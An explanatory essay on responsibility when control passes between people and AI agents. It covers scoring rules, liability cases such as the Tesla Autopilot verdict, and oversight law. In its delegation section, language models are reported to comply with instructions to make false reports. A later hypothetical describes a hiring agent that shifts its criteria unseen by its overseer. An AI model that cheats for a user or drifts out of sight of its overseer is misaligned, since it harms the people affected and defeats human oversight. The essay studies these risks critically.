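Most rules for allocating decisions depend on knowing how good each participant is, and participants may have reasons to lie about it. Suppose an agent correctly judges 80% of pictures of damaged roofs, and the team gives pictures to any volunteer who claims to do better. A volunteer who is right 70% of the time but enjoys being in charge claims 90%. A second volunteer, who is right 90% of the time but wants to go home, claims 70%. Each lie causes ten extra mistakes per 100 pictures.

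Control also affects whether people share what they know. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may keep quiet because a well-informed manager is more likely to overrule them. Suppose a subordinate has a 60% chance of finding their favourite project, and the manager's favourite would be worth only 30% as much to them. The subordinate does better if the manager stays uninformed. A subordinate with the final say could share information safely, because they would follow the manager's suggestion only if they had found nothing themselves. Taking authority away from people who disagree with the organisation may therefore make them share less.

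Mirsky and colleagues mention the same danger with personal assistants, since the people an assistant negotiates with may misstate their constraints to get a better arrangement. They recommend research on strategy-proof mechanisms, rules that make honesty each participant's best choice under stated assumptions. The auction for the charities' drones was one such mechanism. A team that uses one depends less on catching lies afterwards.

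### A payment that rewards honest probabilities

A scoring rule does something similar for predictions. The best-known one is the quadratic or Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. A team could use it like this:

1. A volunteer looks at a picture and states the probability, *r*, that the roof has collapsed.
2. Somebody later checks the building and records 1 if the roof has collapsed and 0 if it hasn't.
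3. The team pays $10 × (1 − (result − *r*)²).

Suppose the volunteer really believes that the probability is 70%.

| Stated probability | Payment if the roof has collapsed | Payment if it hasn't | Average the volunteer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| **70%** | **$9.10** | **$5.10** | **$7.90** |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $7.50 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0 | $7.00 |

If the volunteer believes there is a 70% chance that the roof has collapsed, exaggerating to 90% gains 80 cents if it has and loses $3.20 if it hasn't, an average loss of 40 cents. In general, the expected loss is $10 multiplied by the square of the difference between the probability someone states and the one they believe, so honesty pays best whatever they believe. The square matters because if the team instead paid $10 times the probability that the volunteer gave to the true result, an honest answer of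 70% would earn $5.80 on average and a claim of 100% would earn $7.

After enough roofs, the team can also tell from the scores who is skilled and no longer has to ask. But an honest answer can still be wrong. An overconfident volunteer will sincerely say 90% and lose money until they learn to give lower estimates.

The rule works only if the score is the volunteer's main concern. Someone who values leading the survey at $5 would still gain from a lie that wins them the job but loses them 40 cents. The team would have to raise the $10 to $125 to remove that gain. The team also has to ask about something the volunteer can't influence. Otherwise, a volunteer asked to predict their own accuracy could say 0%, give wrong answers on purpose, and collect the full payment while avoiding further work.

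If nobody checks a building, reports about it can't be scored against what was found, but they can be compared with each other. Jennings and colleagues suggest improving the reputation of volunteers whose reports of how urgent a task is agree with those of professional responders. This could deter careless exaggeration, but it also discourages people from reporting what only they know. A resident might be 90% sure that somebody is trapped in a cellar, yet expect the professionals to call the building low priority because it looks empty. The resident would then protect their reputation by also calling it low priority.

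Collusion is a bigger problem for this substitute than for the original rule. If the team pays two volunteers for agreeing with each other, they can decide to call every building urgent and never look at the pictures. If somebody checks the buildings, the volunteers gain nothing by agreeing on a false answer. A team that can check only a few buildings should therefore choose them at random and keep the choice secret until everyone has reported.

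### Cheating through an agent

People may also become less honest when an agent acts for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard task in which people roll a die in private and report the number. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so claiming a six always paid best. People reported ten rolls themselves or instructed a machine to report for them.

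| How people gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat. A person can turn a dial towards profit and leave the method to the machine, but can't write "if the roll is 2, report 6" without knowing that they are asking for a false report.

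The 15% figure probably exaggerates the difference a little, because only the dial's most accurate setting counted as honest and a setting one notch away counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers measured cheating by the size of the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

Having people set the goals and agents work out the details saves attention and time, but it can also give people cover for dishonesty. A sales manager who tells an agent to "improve the figures" might never ask an employee, or the agent, to invent an order. Requiring people to state the permitted methods along with the goal would remove some of that cover, but it would make giving instructions more work.

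Results for written instructions in ordinary language were closer to those for the explicit rules. People described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and they didn't clearly ask more of it from machines than from other people. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human assistants refused and reported honestly, even though they would have earned more by complying. The language models, however, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Strongly worded prohibitions about the specific task worked best, but the models still often cheated under the researchers' safeguards. Newer models may refuse blatant requests more often, though that wouldn't necessarily help when people use a dial.

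Replacing a person with an agent can remove an employee who would refuse some instructions, a safeguard that nobody had listed as part of the job. This should count in favour of keeping people in some roles even when an agent is more accurate.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough to a shared fund. The effect may differ here partly because a greedy player can ruin their own result, whereas someone who lies about a die loses nothing. Delegating to humans can cause problems too. The paper cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose a human representative to share out money tended to choose the one who would give away the least.

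## Who answers for a decision after control has moved?

Someone who sets a machine to favour profit and lets it cheat can later claim that the machine chose the method. More often, nobody intends harm, and several people and agents have held control before it happens. Working out who should answer for it means asking who caused it, who could have prevented it, and who is legally liable.

Suppose the survey drone prompts a responder to steer it past a damaged wall. Its software has detected that dust has made one sensor unreliable, but the handoff does not include this. The display shows more clearance than there is, the drone hits the wall, and a falling brick injures a volunteer.

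| | Contributed to the accident? | Could have prevented it? | Might have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder | Yes, by steering | Only by refusing the handoff or distrusting the display | Perhaps, if they were careless |
| Company that wrote the software | Yes, through the missing warning | Yes, by making the software pass warnings on | Perhaps, if a court finds the software defective |
| Charity that owns the drone | Yes, by sending it there | Yes, by checking the sensors first | Perhaps, including for its employees' carelessness |

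The software also contributed, but it has no money or legal standing, so any liability has to fall on a person or an organisation. An employer can also be liable for an employee's carelessness even when its managers did nothing wrong. Liability is therefore partly a decision about who should bear the loss, and it does not reliably show who deserves blame.

### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a complex system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little real control. The operator is called a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the system's reputation.

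One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

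Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but they had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

Elish studied famous accidents and how people explained them, so her cases show that operators can be blamed for failures they had little control over, but not how often this happens. The idea needs a limit, or it would excuse every operator. A reasonable test is whether a competent person with the same information, time and controls would probably have avoided the harm.

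That test has a mixed result for the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, a case Elish also discusses. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and an attentive driver might well have braked in time. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had left one person to watch a system that rarely required her to act. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

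### Blaming the agent

The opposite worry is that nobody answers for the harm because everyone can blame the agent. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that if a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do, so it may be unfair to hold either responsible.

Air Canada has already tried something like this defence. Its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline denied that it was liable for the chatbot's answer. A Canadian tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 it rejected that idea and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. This was an easy case, because the airline ran the website and could have corrected the information.

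The defence is harder to dismiss when agents are more autonomous. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that an agent's results may reflect a person's instructions, the goals its designers built in, and later changes to its behaviour. This makes it unclear whether a bad result came from poor supervision, the agent's adaptation or badly designed incentives.

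After an accident, a company may say that nobody could have predicted what its agent did, and also that the supervisor should have stopped it. These claims can both be true only if the supervisor had some way to notice the problem in time. Unpredictable behaviour is also a reason to limit what an agent can do, and the company can set those limits before anyone uses it.

### A jury divides the fault

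In April 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside a parked SUV in Key Largo, Florida, when a Tesla Model S drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit the SUV. The crash killed Benavides and injured Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had bent down to look for his phone.

In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Only the compensation was divided by fault, so Tesla owed about three-quarters of the total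 award despite bearing a third of the responsibility.

Tesla says the driver alone caused the crash. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that he had admitted he wouldn't have crashed if he had paid attention. It also argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the accident.

The plaintiffs blamed Tesla's warnings and three missing features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists in arguing for Tesla:

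- a geofence to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The Chamber of Commerce replies that these features were not standard in 2019, and that the third could make cars brake for hazards that weren't there. This is a serious objection to the braking claim, because Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the manufacturer made the product.

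The argument is less convincing against the geofence, which does not require a car to recognise a parked SUV in the dark. McGee could still have steered down that road himself and dropped his phone, but he might have been less willing to look away if he had known that nothing else was steering. The jury had to judge how likely that was.

The verdict is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, since McGee could see the road, steer and brake, and chose not to look. He could have prevented the crash in its final seconds, but Tesla also had the power to prevent it years earlier, when it decided where Autopilot would work. A court can take both into account by dividing the fault.

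Tesla's practical objection is that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that large verdicts will lead manufacturers to abandon such features. That could happen, but a manufacturer that never had to pay for crashes involving inattentive drivers would have less reason to design against inattention. Which effect is larger depends on how many crashes a feature prevents and how many it encourages, and a single verdict doesn't measure either.

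Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court used Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit on punitive damages would be about $128 million.

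The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

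### Setting the rule before the journey

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles part of this question before a journey begins. It applies to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, which must be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring them. Autopilot in a 2019 Model S would not qualify because the driver had to watch the road, so under the Act someone in McGee's position would be an ordinary driver with no special protection.

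In an authorised car, the person who could take control but isn't driving is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, including speeding or running a red light. They must still be fit to drive and make sure the car is insured. The company behind the driving system answers to a regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation.

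The immunity can end after the car makes a transition demand. The Act gives the person a transition period, say ten seconds, in which to take over.

| Time after the demand | What happens | Is the person immune for the driving? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The car, still driving itself, runs a red light | Yes |
| 8 seconds | The person takes control and then speeds | No |
| 10 seconds | The period ends and the person has not responded | No, from this point on |

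In the last case, legal responsibility passes to someone who has not taken control. This gives people a reason to respond, and it seems fair when someone has ignored the alarm to finish a film. But the length of the period matters as much as the immunity, because the rule could turn the user-in-charge into a moral crumple zone if people need longer than that to take over safely. An unclear alarm could have the same effect.

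Under a separate law from 2018, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to wait for a court to divide the blame. The Florida case, by contrast, is still under appeal more than seven years after the crash.

The Act became law in May 2024, but the immunity depends on an authorisation scheme that the government plans to have fully in place in the second half of 2027. In 2025 ministers moved the planned start of small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses to an earlier date, spring 2026, under separate permits. Until the government authorises cars under the full scheme, people who use driver assistance in Britain remain responsible as drivers.

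### When an overseer has authority but little control

The European Union's AI Act takes another approach, which is to require that somebody can supervise the system. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. (Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle rules.) Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

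- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it is behaving abnormally
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

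These duties were to apply from August 2026. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An overseer may have all the formal powers and still lose control. Lou and colleagues call this "oversight decoupling". The overseer sees sensible results and assumes that supervision is working, but can't see that the agent has changed how it reaches them. They develop the idea from theory and don't measure how often it happens.

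Suppose an agent narrows 2,000 job applications to 20 and explains each choice. A manager can reject any of the 20 or switch the agent off. After an update, the agent starts marking down people who took time off to care for a relative. The 20 still look like good candidates, so the manager sees no reason to reject any of them or switch the agent off.

A stop button alone wouldn't satisfy Article 14 here, because the manager also has to be able to detect abnormal behaviour. The provider could let the manager see a random sample of rejected applications. If the update had caused 5% of the rejections by mistake, a sample of 50 would include at least one of those mistakes 92% of the time. The manager would still have to recognise it, and a single case might look like an ordinary disagreement.

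Lou and colleagues suggest checkpoints where an agent needs fresh permission, for instance before it goes beyond its original task, makes an irreversible commitment or passes work to another system. Adding major updates to that list would make sense. Each checkpoint lets the person decide while the decision can still change the result, though habitual approval could make these decisions a formality too.

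Article 14 is therefore a better standard than nominal authority, but much depends on how regulators interpret "effectively". The law doesn't set a minimum time for each review. Someone who checks 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, even with no breaks. If the organisation then blames that person for a mistake nobody could have found in 72 seconds, its oversight arrangement has created a moral crumple zone.

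### A record of one drone decision

An investigator needs a record of what happened to test any of these claims. For a handoff, the record has to show who held control, what they knew, what they could still change, and where each piece of information came from.

The record of sources, people and methods that Jennings and colleagues called for is known as provenance. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, has three matching parts. An *entity* is a thing such as a report or a command, an *activity* is something that happens over time, and an *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. In PROV, unlike in the rest of this subject, an agent can be a person or an organisation as well as software.

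Here is a short record of the drone accident, in simplified PROV notation.

| Record | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `wasAttributedTo(status-report, sensor-monitor)` | The sensor monitor produced a report warning of dust |
| `used(write-note, status-report, 14:27)` | The process that wrote the handoff note used that report |
| `wasAssociatedWith(write-note, drone-software-3.2)` | Version 3.2 of the drone's software ran this process |
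| `wasGeneratedBy(handoff-note, write-note, 14:28)` | The process produced the note, which doesn't mention dust |
| `used(steer, handoff-note, 14:30)` | The responder's controls displayed the note when steering began |
| `used(steer, control-settings, 14:30)` | The settings let the responder steer or stop the drone, but not see the sensor reports |
| `wasAssociatedWith(steer, responder)` | The responder did the steering |
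| `actedOnBehalfOf(responder, charity)` | The responder was working for the charity |
| `wasGeneratedBy(move-left, steer, 14:32)` | The steering produced the command that led to the collision |

An ordinary flight log might contain only the last command and the responder's name, which would make the accident look like a steering error. This PROV record shows that the software had the warning three minutes before the responder took over, but the software left it out of the note. The investigator also needs the contents of the note and the settings, because PROV describes how things are connected and doesn't store their full contents.

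Teams can easily forget to save the settings. PROV has no standard relation for showing who could have stopped an action, so the team has to save the controls and permissions in force at the time. For an agent that changes between tasks, the team should also save the software version, the instructions and the available tools. Otherwise, an investigator might test a newer version and wrongly conclude that the fault never existed.

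Jennings and colleagues warn that human activities are hard to record reliably, that delayed messages can leave provenance incomplete, and that people struggle to understand very detailed records. They suggest using probabilities to represent uncertain events and combining common patterns into simpler summaries. Both would help with a large team, but a summary that combined reading the report and writing the note into one step would hide the mistake in this example.

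It also matters who keeps the record. In the Florida case, Tesla said it didn't have key data about the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and that Tesla later said in court that it had the data on its servers. Tesla notes that the judge rejected the claim that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Even an honest mistake of this kind is a good reason for an independent body to hold a copy of the record.

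More detailed records have drawbacks for the people in them. A volunteer may not want a charity to keep a record of their location and every hesitation for years, and could decide not to take part. Jennings and colleagues argue that people need continuing control over how others use data about them, and that agreeing once to a long set of terms is not enough. A team could keep handoff records for a fixed period and let only accident investigators see them, although some harm takes longer than that to appear.

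### What a record cannot settle

The record of the drone accident shows that the controls displayed the note, but not that the responder read or understood it. Asking the responder afterwards helps only a little, because memory is unreliable and the responder may fear blame. An agent's explanation can also be unreliable, since a language model can give a plausible reason for its action that differs from the actual cause.

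A record also can't directly show what would have happened otherwise. If the note had mentioned dust, the responder might have refused to steer, or flown more slowly and still hit the wall. Investigators could repeat the flight in a simulator, giving other responders a note that mentions the dust. If 18 of 20 stopped after reading it, that would be good evidence that the omission mattered, but it wouldn't prove what this responder would have done.

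Where the record starts can shift blame. If it begins at 14:27, it leaves out the engineer who decided months earlier that handoff notes should be short, and the manager who cancelled the sensor checks to save time. Three Mile Island looks much more like an operators' error if the record begins with the pumps and omits the earlier weeks of trouble with the pipe.

Even if the record were complete and two investigators accepted every entry, their values could lead them to disagree about whether the charity should have sent a drone with a dusty sensor close to a wall when engineers urgently needed the photograph.
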